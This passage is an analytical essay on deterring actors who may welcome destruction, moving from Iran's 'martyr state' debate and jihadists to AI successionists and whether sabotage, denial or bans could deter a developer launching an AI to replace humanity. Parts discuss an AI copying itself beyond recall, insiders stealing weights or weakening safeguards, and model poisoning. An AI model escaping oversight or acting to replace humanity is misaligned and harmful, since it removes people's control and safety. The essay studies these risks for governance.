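The best-known argument that a government might welcome its own destruction is the historian Bernard Lewis's *August 22* (2006), published in the *Wall Street Journal*. Lewis claimed that Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and his followers believed that the final struggle between good and evil had begun. He argued that because they expected believers to go to heaven and their enemies to hell, the prospect of mutual destruction, which had deterred Washington and Moscow, was "an inducement" to them rather than "a constraint". He also suggested that Iran might attack on 22 August, a date with religious meaning that year, though he said this was far from certain. On that day Iran offered to resume talks about its nuclear programme, as Boing Boing's *World still here* (2006) reported.

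The main text Lewis cited was a passage by Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, in an Iranian schoolbook. Khomeini said that Muslims would either win or become martyrs, and that "in both cases, victory and success are ours". But the passage is about what will happen if unbelievers stand against Islam, and it presents death as bearable, not as preferable to victory. In 1988, after eight years of war with Iraq, Khomeini accepted a ceasefire and compared it to drinking poison. If he had thought martyrdom was as good as victory, he could have fought on.

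In *Is Iran a Martyr State* (2009), the national security analyst Andrew Grotto objected that the martyr state theory makes "bold, even radical claims" (quoted in Scoblete, *How Bad Arguments About Iran Spread*, 2013). He wrote that no government in recorded history had deliberately followed policies it knew would destroy it. The claim that Iran would do so would therefore need unusually good evidence. Its supporters mostly had speeches, many of them by Ahmadinejad, although Khamenei controlled foreign policy.

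Grotto's historical claim is broadly right, though some leaders have preferred ruin once they had lost. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, factories and power stations. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many local officials obstructed the order, which shows that a leader who wants to destroy his country depends on many people who may not share that wish.

Iran's conduct over the following years also looked like calculation. By 2023 it could have built nuclear weapons quickly but had not done so. Rulers who wanted a nuclear war would have had no reason to hold off building them. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) treats Iran's position as hedging, in which a state hopes that being close to a bomb will frighten its enemies but risks provoking them to attack first. According to Lawfare, Iran also supported armed groups abroad, partly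 to deter the United States and Israel and partly to win concessions in negotiations.

Some writers still believe Iran has a plan for national suicide. In *Iran's Kamikaze Doctrine*, Perez-Shakdam says officials told her of preparations to wreck the country's own refineries, dams and cities if foreign enemies threatened the regime's hold on power. This is one person's account of private conversations. Even if it is accurate, the plan was to be carried out only if Iran's enemies threatened the regime, which makes it a threat meant to keep the regime in power.

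After American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei in February 2026, Iran launched the largest retaliatory strikes in its history, according to QOSHE's *Iran's long walk toward Jerusalem* (2026). Restraint no longer offered Iran's leaders much safety because their enemies were already killing them, so even a regime that wanted to survive had reason to hit back hard. The scale of the response therefore does not clearly support Lewis.

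### Deterring people who consider themselves dead

Murawiec (2006), in *Deterring Those Who Are Already Dead*, applied the pessimistic view to militant Islam as a whole. His answer to how jihadists can be deterred was "Mainly, we do not." He argued that deterrence works only on an enemy who makes the same kind of calculation as the deterrer. In his account, the jihadist trades a worthless life on earth for God's triumph and his own eternal bliss, and lives in an imagined reality that events cannot correct.

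His evidence is largely atrocities and bloodthirsty quotations, which show that some militants glorify killing but not what they would do if threatened with a particular loss. He also treats Hamas, Hezbollah, the Taliban and Iran's rulers as having one outlook, although Hezbollah had by then kept a limited bargain with Israel for most of a decade. His claim that most believers disregard their prophets' failures has become much harder to defend.

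The end of the paper further weakens Murawiec's case. He praises the way European rulers crushed the Anabaptists, a radical Christian movement that seized the German city of Münster in 1534. The victors executed the leaders and hung their bodies in cages from a church tower. The survivors hid and waited for better days because, he says, they had found that their insurgency was hopeless. He adds that Muslim conquerors also stopped when they met a stronger enemy, and found scholars to justify stopping. But people who hold back because they expect to lose are responding to their prospects, which he said fanatics could not do.

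Murawiec also recommends giving the jihadist a "lonely, useless, ignored death", which would deny glory to a man who wants it. This resembles the refusal to publish mass killers' names, but it depends on the militants' own media staying silent, which a government can't arrange.

### Professed and operative belief

Much of the disagreement comes from treating what people say as a guide to what they will do. A professed belief is one that a person declares, perhaps to attract recruits or frighten enemies, while an operative belief guides his choices when acting on it requires sacrifice. Baghdadi said that Islamic State would never stop fighting "even if only one soldier remains", as The Jerusalem Post recalled, but his men left Dabiq while many of them were still alive. MEMRI's *Iranian Women's Magazine Shut Down for Publishing Investigative Article on Martyrdom Movement* describes Iranians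 signing up for suicide missions at public ceremonies, but signing is easy and they may never have to keep the promise.

Four kinds of conduct help to show which beliefs are operative:

| Conduct | Beliefs it counts against | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding from the enemy | Destruction is the goal; persecution helps the cause | He may be saving himself for a planned attack |
| Keeping fighters or weapons in reserve | Victory is certain; destruction is the goal | He may think God expects prudence, or be preparing a last battle |
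| Delaying for a better chance | The act is a duty whatever its results | His doctrine may allow delay |
| Bargaining, and keeping the bargain | Destruction is the goal; the act is a duty whatever its results | He may be buying time |

Any of these is better evidence when the person loses something by it, such as territory or the respect of his followers. For example, Iran's 1988 ceasefire is stronger evidence than an offer of talks, because Khomeini had publicly promised to fight until victory.

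Diamond, a blogger at the *Times of Israel*, accepts that Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas have all shown patience or restraint, but argues that an actor can be careful for years in the service of a goal that includes its own destruction. He points to Iran's "human wave" attacks against Iraq, in which commanders sent poorly trained volunteers to their deaths. His warning about the long run is fair, and Hamas's attack in October 2023 showed how dangerous it can be to mistake patience for moderation. But an actor that is waiting for a better chance is still responding to its current chances of success. A state may be able to keep it waiting, although it would be unwise to rely on threats alone.

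The Jerusalem Post makes the same mistake as Murawiec when it cites an analyst who wants to discard deterrence because jihadist armies strike when the timing suits them. If an army waits for a suitable moment, its opponents can deter it by persuading it that the moment is unsuitable.

Whether someone wants martyrdom has to be judged from that person's own conduct. Osama bin Laden praised martyrdom while hiding for almost ten years, and Baghdadi hid until American soldiers cornered him in 2019, when he blew himself up along with children he had taken into a tunnel. Both evidently preferred staying alive to early martyrdom, at least while they could still lead. Their caution is not evidence about the volunteers they sent to die, some of whom held the beliefs their leaders only professed.

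## People who want AI to replace humanity, and what they value

Successionists believe that AI should replace humanity, or at least that this would be morally acceptable. Nearly everything known about them comes from what they say, since none of them has yet had the chance to hand the world over to AI. Holding this view doesn't make someone a fanatic, and many other people share parts of it. For example, someone can expect AI to replace us and dread it, or want AI to make most important decisions while people live on in comfort.

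The idea that AI should replace humanity is older than the present AI boom. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Robot* (1999) that intelligent machines might soon displace people altogether. He was not very alarmed, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children and thought that parents should eventually make way for their children.

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans against digital minds. The physicist Max Tegmark witnessed an argument between them at a party in California and described it in *Life 3.0* (2017), and Musk has often told the story too. In Tegmark's account, Page thought that digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that setting it free would almost certainly turn out well. Someone can believe this without wanting people to die. Page does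 not seem to have given his own version in public.

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes a more recent gathering, an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. She attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told her he wanted humans to merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a large AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and would carry on the human spirit.

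People who want or would accept AI replacing humanity can hold at least four positions: that AI should replace us only if it is better than we are, that replacement is inevitable and we should accept it, that speeding up progress matters more than who survives, and that human extinction is good in itself.

### Only if the successor is better

Daniel Faggella, the market researcher who organised the symposium, wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so morally valuable that we would prefer it to decide the future. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asks why we should stop AI if it could carry the flame further and have experiences far better than ours. He told the audience in New York that the alternative was to tie morality forever "to 23 chromosomes".

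His best argument is that a being's moral importance depends on what it can experience, understand and do, not on what it is made of. Most people already accept that skin colour doesn't affect how much someone's pain matters. If being made of carbon or silicon is just as irrelevant, preferring humans merely because they are human looks like another prejudice.

Samuel replies in Vox that things are always valuable to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. But conscious AIs would be valuable to themselves too, so this doesn't tell us whose interests should prevail. *Why I am not a successionist*, an essay on an online forum, makes a better case for humanity. It compares our evolution from apes with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. Even if the llamas were better at everything,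 the chimpanzees could reasonably object because, unlike the apes who evolved into humans, they would have no descendants in that future.

Faggella also conflates creating better beings with removing the existing ones. If conscious AIs would live wonderful lives, that is a reason to have them as well as people. A family doesn't gain the right to evict me just because they would be happier in my house than I am. To justify replacement, Faggella would also have to argue that there isn't room for both, or that AIs would make so much better use of our share of the world that we ought to give it up.

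Even someone who accepts that claim has reason to wait, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. Suppose humanity's future is worth 1, and an AI civilisation would be worth 10 if it were conscious and nothing if it were not. If the chance that it would be conscious is 50%, replacing humanity now is worth 5 on average. Now suppose research could settle the question first, but the delay would reduce the AI civilisation's value by 1%, to 9.9. Waiting would then be worth 5.45 on average (0.5 × 9.9 + 0.5 × 1), which is more than 5 because humanity would still exist if the machines turned out not to be conscious.

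Faggella seems to accept at least part of this. In June 2025, Kylie Robison reported for WIRED on an earlier symposium at a San Francisco mansion, where he told guests that a successor must be conscious and able to keep developing, and warned that the present race to build powerful AI was reckless. He told Robison that the group did not advocate the destruction of humanity and, if anything, favoured slowing AI down.

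The idea of replacing humanity with AI may attract more people as AI systems become more likeable. A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about successionism, thought it would be crazy to replace every human with a copy of a current model, partly because such a world could not sustain itself. But the reader could imagine people one day finding their own AI so compassionate and intelligent that the idea appealed to them.

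Handing decisions to AIs is a more modest proposal than replacing humanity with them. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humanity should entrust most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values through reflection, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. People could accept this and still expect humans to flourish, although humans might find it hard to regain control of those decisions.

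### Inevitable, and therefore to be welcomed

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, is the most eminent scientist to defend succession openly. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that it is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
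2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. He sees this as the start of the universe's fourth age, after the ages of dust, of stars, and of planets with life. The fourth is an age of designed beings, which their makers understand and can therefore improve deliberately. He thinks we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring or as strangers, and he recommends taking pride in them.

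The best argument for Sutton's attitude is that if nobody can stop AI from becoming more powerful than people, trying to hold it down permanently wastes effort and could teach it to treat us as enemies. Sutton also objects to control on moral grounds. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

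But his four steps do not lead to human extinction. Augmented humans would still be people, and beings that gain power over others don't always destroy them. The fourth step is doubtful even as a claim about power. The cleverest people seldom run countries, because power also depends on laws, property, weapons and whom others are willing to obey. As for the first step, governments that agreed on very little still banned biological weapons, though the Soviet Union secretly broke that ban for years.

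An inevitable event can also happen earlier or later, and go better or worse. Everyone dies, but doctors still try to keep people alive. Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but still wanted to influence what came next. He pointed out that we would worry about handing power to future humans if we expected them to be Nazis, so calling AIs our offspring does little to settle whether we should hand them power. Sutton replied that most people have never had much control over the world, that humanity's record is poor, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist on a particular future.

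Sutton's optimism varies. He told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, but NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he called the creation of superintelligent agents, which he put several decades away, an "unalloyed good". He also told Patel that any change should be voluntary. If most people refuse, this conflicts with his argument that the most intelligent beings will inevitably take power, because either the change is imposed on people or they can prevent it.

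### Acceleration, whoever survives

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, is a founder of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. He and a pseudonymous co-author, bayeslord, set out its reasoning, which starts from physics, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). Living things capture energy that can do useful work and convert it into entropy, or roughly, disorder. The *Notes* claim that the universe strongly favours arrangements of matter that are better at this, and that evolution, intelligence and capitalism are all examples. They conclude that effective accelerationists should follow "the will of the universe" and help intelligence to spread as fast as it can.

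The political argument doesn't depend on the physics. A government has to regulate a complicated society with crude models and incomplete information. If many people experiment freely, some will find useful things that no planner would have thought of, whereas a central authority's mistakes affect everyone. Verdon and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it, and infer that a society should protect variety to keep adapting. Excessive caution does cause harm. Countries that stopped building nuclear power stations, for example, often burned more coal instead.

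However, the physics doesn't give anyone a reason to help, because what nature tends to do is a different question from what people ought to do. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her body to feed younger organisms.

Fisher's theorem also assumes a population that survives its failures. Ordinary competition meets this condition because other companies carry on when one fails, but nobody would be left to learn from an experiment that killed everyone. The *Notes* also offer the reassurance that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but give no evidence. This claim matters because Verdon wants to carry "the light of consciousness" to the stars, and that goal would fail if unconscious machines replaced humanity.

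Even people who care only about the long-run future have reason to put safety before speed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that delaying space settlement would prevent an enormous number of possible lives. But the universe will remain habitable for billions of years, so he concluded that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. An accelerationist can answer that delay adds risks too, such as war or a tyranny that permanently ends progress, and the disagreement is then about which risk is larger.

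Whether Verdon accepts human extinction is disputed. The *Notes* don't call for it, but they say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that some adherents, including Verdon, consider themselves post-humanists. The line about the substrate is compatible with a future with or without people. Samuel's description of e/acc as developing AI quickly "even at the expense of humanity" is her own summary. A reader of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critical essay, complained that it discussed what one of Verdon's opponents thought he believed instead of what he had written, and then quoted the line about the substrate. Nick Land, an earlier accelerationist whom the *Notes* cite, was blunter in his essay *Meltdown* (1994): "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

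### Extinction as a good thing

Faggella, Sutton and Verdon all want more intelligence in the universe. People who think human extinction is good in itself usually want less suffering or less damage to nature, and most have no particular interest in AI. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, cite the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement of 1991 as one of several groups that have openly called for extinction. As its name suggests, the movement wants extinction to come about through people choosing to stop having children, not through killing.

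In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the philosopher David Benatar gives the most careful argument that it would be better if humanity gradually died out. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone exists who misses it. He concludes that creating a person harms them, because their life will contain pain, and has no advantage over not creating them, because someone who never exists misses nothing. Other people reach a similar conclusion from the harm humans do to animals.

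Most critics reject Benatar's asymmetry. If unfelt pain can count as good when nobody exists, they say, then missing joy can count as bad. Most people are also glad to be alive, so Benatar has to say that they are mistaken about their own lives. A different objection to the ecological version is that humans are the only animals that could protect other species from an asteroid or choose to reduce their suffering. An essay in The New York Review of Books concedes that our disappearance might be a net gain for the planet, but suggests that embracing it enthusiastically would go too far.

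Benatar's argument also counts against a conscious successor, because an AI that can feel pain would have been better off not existing either. Someone persuaded by him should hope for an empty world or an unconscious machine, which Faggella would consider a disaster. The humanist writer Sarah Bakewell says the two opposite outlooks "meet at the extremes", because both want to leave present-day humanity behind. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, rejects the supposed symmetry between transhumanism, which aims to enhance people, and antihumanism. He is right that the aims differ, but Bakewell's point may matter more to people who would not survive either outcome.

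### How common these views are

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of AI developers whether they want AI to replace humanity. The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), asked 2,778 of them what they expected, which measures fear or expectation rather than approval. Between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

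There are only impressions of how many people approve of AI replacing humanity. Andrew Critch has recalled that more than 5% of the AI professionals with whom he had discussed human extinction thought it morally acceptable, and that about another 5% thought it would be good. He was counting from memory, and only among people who happened to discuss the subject with him. *Why I am not a successionist* claims that a large fraction of people working on AI safety would accept replacement by a sufficiently good AI, but gives no count. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that few people held such beliefs but that some of them were in influential positions.

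Samuel goes further, calling the view highly influential, but much of her evidence concerns sympathy for e/acc. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but he also insisted there that the machines work for us. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once told Verdon online that "you cannot outaccelerate me", which reads as a joke about speed. Attending a symposium is weak evidence too, since one speaker in New York, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool.

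Surveys of the public are somewhat more informative. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction and found that most thought humanity should prevent it. Their survey did not cover replacement by a superior AI, so even the public's answer to Faggella's question is uncertain.

Where believers work may matter more than how many there are. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun argued that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs carry unusual weight. She was troubled that prominent people in the industry could not even agree that humans should stay in control.

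### Belief, advocacy and secret building

The researcher who told Samuel he was "okay with" extinction was stating a belief. Sutton and Faggella go further by advocating succession in public, where others can argue with them. Secretly building a successor, or weakening the safeguards that would stop one from taking over, would go beyond advocacy. There is no public evidence that any named developer has done either. Critch and Tsimerman's story about a small group using AI to kill everyone is fiction, meant as a warning.

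Headlines can blur these differences. David Price's essay in the *Wall Street Journal* described people he called "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore reported on it in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but wrote in the article itself only that some are "pretty okay" with humanity being subjugated, replaced or wiped out. Being content with an outcome is different from working to bring it about, though someone who is content may do less to prevent it.

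None of the successionists named here is known to have advocated violence. Sutton wants people to consent, Faggella wants more caution, Verdon wants open competition, and the reports about Page concern an argument at a party. Benatar also opposes killing people to bring about extinction. The clearest case of violence came from someone outside this group who was not trying to replace people with AI. In May 2025, a man who believed human life should end bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people nearby.

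### What they would hate to lose

The four positions imply different fears:

| Position | What its holder would hate to lose | An outcome the holder should regard as a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the successor is better | The quality of the successor and the continuation of consciousness | A powerful but unfeeling machine displaces humanity and stops developing |
| Inevitable, so accept it | Freedom from central control, and a transition people can be proud of | A world authority decides who may build AI and keeps AIs permanently subordinate |
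| Acceleration above all | Speed, competition and the freedom to build | A long moratorium, or a single government or company with a monopoly |
| Extinction is good in itself | The end of suffering or of damage to nature | AI spreads suffering to other planets |

These are inferences from what people say in favour of their views. The evidence is best for Sutton, who has made the same political point to several audiences. In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) opposed centralised control based on fear and called for decentralised cooperation. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he had made the same case in Edmonton, where he described such cooperation as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit.

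People who hold any of these positions could care about their standing among peers. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, while people gained status by building something disruptive. A developer might therefore sound less worried about extinction than he is, or keep quiet about his doubts. Humanists would respect him less for talking carelessly about extinction, so the effect depends on whose opinion he values.

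The desire for personal credit is harder to document. Sutton takes pride in what humanity has made and does not ask for personal glory. The claim that some leaders of AI companies would risk everyone's death for a place in history is mostly second-hand. In a podcast interview in late 2025, for example, the technology critic Tristan Harris passed on an unnamed friend's account of private conversations with people in the industry, who were also unnamed. These people reportedly thought that digital life would inevitably replace biological life, that this was good, and that since they would die anyway, they would rather start the fire and see what happened.

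Musk said something milder on the record in July 2025, when his company xAI launched a new model. He said he expected AI to be good for humanity, but that even if it weren't, he would like to be alive to see it. That sounds more like curiosity than a wish for fame. Unlike Herostratus, a developer who does want fame would have only the AI to remember him if nobody survived, and it may not care who built it.

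## Whether threats to their vision could deter AI developers who want humanity replaced

No published study appears to have tested whether any threat deters successionists. Critch and Tsimerman come closest by describing how a small group might deliberately use AI to kill everyone. But they leave out remedies on purpose, because these raise political questions about who should hold the power to prevent such a disaster. Any claim about what would deter a successionist is therefore an inference from what successionists say and how other committed people have behaved.

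Many successionists could probably be deterred by ordinary personal penalties. An engineer who thinks AI should replace humanity may still have a family, a salary and company shares, and be no more willing to risk prison than anyone else. Threats to the vision itself matter only for a developer who would give up all of this for it.

### A developer who wants a worthy successor

A hypothetical developer cares only about whether a worthy successor, in Faggella's sense, eventually takes over from humanity. He thinks his system is nearly good enough. He puts the chance of a worthy successor at 60% if he waits for more research and wider consent, 70% if he launches his system alone and nobody stops him, and 40% if he launches it and the state responds in time by seizing his computers, banning his methods and halting similar work for years. These invented figures represent his beliefs, which may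 be wrong.

Let *q* again be the chance, in his eyes, that the state completes its response in time. Launching then gives a worthy successor a chance, in per cent, of

70(1 − *q*) + 40*q* = 70 − 30*q*.

He does better by waiting when this is below 60, which is when *q* is greater than 1/3. The strength of his devotion cancels out, as it does for a militant group and its cause.

Now suppose that other developers would complete his project after the state stopped him, so that the response cuts the chance only to 65%. Launching gives 70 − 5*q*, which is below 60 only if *q* exceeds 2. No threat can deter him, because even certain punishment leaves his cause with a better chance than waiting would. This result requires his attempt to give the other developers something they would otherwise lack, such as a published copy of his system. If they would have the same means had he waited, their work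 would raise the 60% as well. A government that wants to deter him therefore has to stop the system from spreading as well as stop him.

Timing matters just as much. If the launch is irreversible, perhaps because the system has copied itself to computers around the world, a later response does not reduce its chances. That response counts as no response, so *q* is zero. He then compares 70% with 60% and launches, even if the government is powerful and sincerely determined to punish him.

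To respond in time, the state has to notice what he is doing, decide to act, and finish before the launch. Suppose he thinks it has an 80% chance of noticing, a 70% chance of acting if it notices, and a 60% chance of finishing in time if it acts. The product, *q*, is about 34%, barely enough to deter him. If any one of these estimates were ten percentage points lower, he would launch.

### What a government can find and stop

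A government has a good chance of noticing the largest projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most advanced AI work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Satellites can photograph these buildings, and power companies know how much electricity they use. Hendrycks and Khoja also think the supply of advanced chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. Because the hardware is so expensive, a lone successionist would have to run or work for one of a few rich companies to build a leading system.

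The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called people who would be happy to see machines replace humanity "a fringe", according to Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who's going to control that power?*, but added that they could have a lot of power.

A government can do more to companies on its own territory than a foreign enemy can, because it can inspect them, require licences and cut off their electricity. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. Italy needed no force, but the order interrupted a service in one country and did not stop anyone from training a new model.

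Stopping one company may not set the whole field back by much. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, and no government can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If everyone else carried on, shutting down the leading project might delay a given ability by only a few months.

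But the four-month gap does not mean small groups can cheaply match the leaders, because the companies that publish the best open models also train them in large data centres, which governments could find and close too. Governments would have to act together, however. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, report a marked increase in the number of organisations openly pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field. These organisations include Meta in the United States and Alibaba in China, so a halt ordered by Washington alone would leave some of them at work. In the example, a purely American response might reduce the developer's chance of success only to 55%, rather than to 40%, and he would then hold back only if *q* exceeded 2/3.

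An employee of a large company would be harder to catch than its owner. He needs no data centre of his own, because he could steal a model's weights or quietly weaken the safeguards of a system his employer is already training. The building would look the same from above, so probably only the company's own controls would reveal him. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. They are worried about foreign spies, but an insider would presumably get past that security even more easily.

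Even a government that noticed in time might not act. Vox reported that guests at the New York symposium included people from think tanks that directly shape American AI policy. It also reported that some of the rich investors it links to successionism are on good terms with the Trump administration. A developer with such connections may expect the government to hesitate.

### The threat of sabotage

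The best-known proposal for deterring dangerous AI projects concerns rivalry between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a state with the world's only superintelligence might overpower its rivals or lose control of the system. Other states would fear both outcomes, so they would have reason to sabotage the project first. If every state knows that its rivals can do this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may arise anyway, not advocating attacks.

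States could start with mild sabotage and become more aggressive if it failed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes measures ranging from cyberattacks and "model poisoning" (corrupting a system during training) to destroying data centres. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, also mentions physical attacks on energy supplies.

MAIM is closer to denial than to punishment, because the saboteur makes the project fail rather than retaliating for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND. A state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope to escape sabotage.

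The same objection applies to the lone developer. Suppose sabotage only returns him to the 60% chance of success he would have had by waiting. Launching then gives him a chance of 70 − 10*q* percent, which is never below 60, so trying never lowers his chances. To deter him, the response must leave his cause worse off than waiting would have. The state could permanently exclude him from the field or ban the line of research he thinks most promising.

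Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage threats are useful even against a rival who will not give up. The rival has to spend money protecting its project, which slows it down. States can also reserve their strongest threats for the most dangerous methods, especially fully automated research in which AIs design their own successors, to push the rival towards safer ones. These benefits are real, but they don't deter a successionist, who can still pursue the same goal more slowly and by a different method.

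Of these measures, only model poisoning directly targets what the developer in the example values, the quality of the successor. It is also the most reckless, because if he didn't notice the damage, or launched the system anyway, everyone else would have to live with a powerful AI that the state had deliberately made worse.

All of this assumes that the saboteurs have enough warning. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the main assumption behind such threats is that outsiders can watch for a certain level of progress and interrupt it before smarter systems follow. Abecassis argues that automated research could go from that level to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years according to most projections. Nobody has observed the process, so neither estimate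 is well tested. If Abecassis is right, a state that waits for automated research to begin will usually act too late, and *q* will be close to zero.

### Why the threat may expire

Sabotage also depends on the project being easy to find, and AI projects may become harder to find. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence of this kind can slow AI but is unlikely to stop it permanently. They point out that better algorithms and chips reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and that developers are learning to spread training across many sites. Eventually developers could go beyond today's most advanced systems without a giant data centre, which would leave states with nothing obvious to watch or destroy.

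The threat of sabotage may become more dangerous before it stops working. If companies use AI to strengthen their defences against hackers, governments may have only missiles left to sabotage them with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state bombing a data centre because it wrongly believes that a rival is training the most advanced AI so far there, an attack that could lead to nuclear war. They still think deterrence deserves consideration, since it might give researchers several years to make AI safer. Hendrycks and Khoja also want to gain only a few years, during which states could agree on inspections and other ways to check on one another.

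Deterring a rival government for a few years might be enough, because its leaders and interests may change. A patient successionist could wait those years out. If he expects to be able to train a successor secretly in ten years, he can obey the law until then and launch when *q* is close to zero. In the meantime, observers would mistake his restraint for successful deterrence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not rely on deterrence to restrain people like him. It proposes MAIM for rational states that want to survive, and denial for terrorists and other rogue actors: tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and keeping dangerous abilities out of public systems. A state fears losing control of a superintelligence, but some successionists would welcome that loss and might regard an AI that no government could switch off as a success.

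Some critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that MAIM would work even between states. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney question whether powerful states would see the danger soon enough to threaten anyone. That criticism applies more strongly to a single developer, whom a government may never have heard of.

### What a government could promise

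The developer in the example waits only because he thinks patience gives a worthy successor a good chance. If he came to believe that no government would ever permit succession, he might lower that estimate from 60% to 30%. He would then hold back only if *q* exceeded 4/3, which is impossible. Even if he is certain that the state will stop him, a launch still gives him a 40% chance, so he will wait only if he thinks waiting offers more than that.

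This makes assurance very difficult. Governments answer to human beings, and few voters would accept a promise that AI may replace them later if developers behave well now. If someone's only goal is the end of humanity, his aims are exactly opposed to the state's, so only denial can work.

Most of the successionists described earlier want other things too, and a government could offer some of them. It could promise Faggella's followers serious research on machine consciousness and legal protection for AIs that turn out to be conscious. Sutton would presumably welcome a promise not to put all AI under one central authority. Accelerationists want freedom to build, which a government could guarantee for most products while restricting only the most dangerous experiments. The government could make all these promises without approving of replacing humanity, though it would have to leave that question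 to later generations.

The offer is weak because no government can bind its successors for fifty years. It is also risky, since a society that keeps the question open is somewhat more likely to end up with AI in charge than one that permanently forbids AI succession. Someone who thinks humanity's replacement would be the worst possible outcome could reasonably refuse to take that risk and rely on inspections and locked doors instead.

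### Halting the whole field

Threatening a long halt to all advanced AI work would be unfair to most researchers and open to abuse, though it might seem the most effective deterrent to an accelerationist, for whom a halt would be a disaster. Most AI researchers do not want humanity replaced. If the state stopped all their work because one developer had tried to launch a successor, it would be punishing thousands of people for something they opposed and could not have prevented. The threat might make them watch their colleagues more closely, which would help. But it would also let any one of them shut down the field, and someone who merely wanted AI stopped could stage an attempt at succession to trigger the halt.

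A government can justify a general halt much more easily as a safety measure. If superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build, the state can ban everyone from building it, just as it bans well-meaning people from keeping explosives at home. But a ban that applies no matter how successionists behave gives them no reason to behave well. It may still prevent a launch through denial, by depriving them of chips and colleagues.

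The ban can also include a threat against violators. MIRI cites a 2023 *TIME* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, proposed an international moratorium on the most advanced AI work. He wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". This would threaten violators instead of the whole field, and it would reach a developer who had moved his computers to a country outside the agreement. But it also carries the risk of war that worries Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

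### Hurrying, hiding and lobbying

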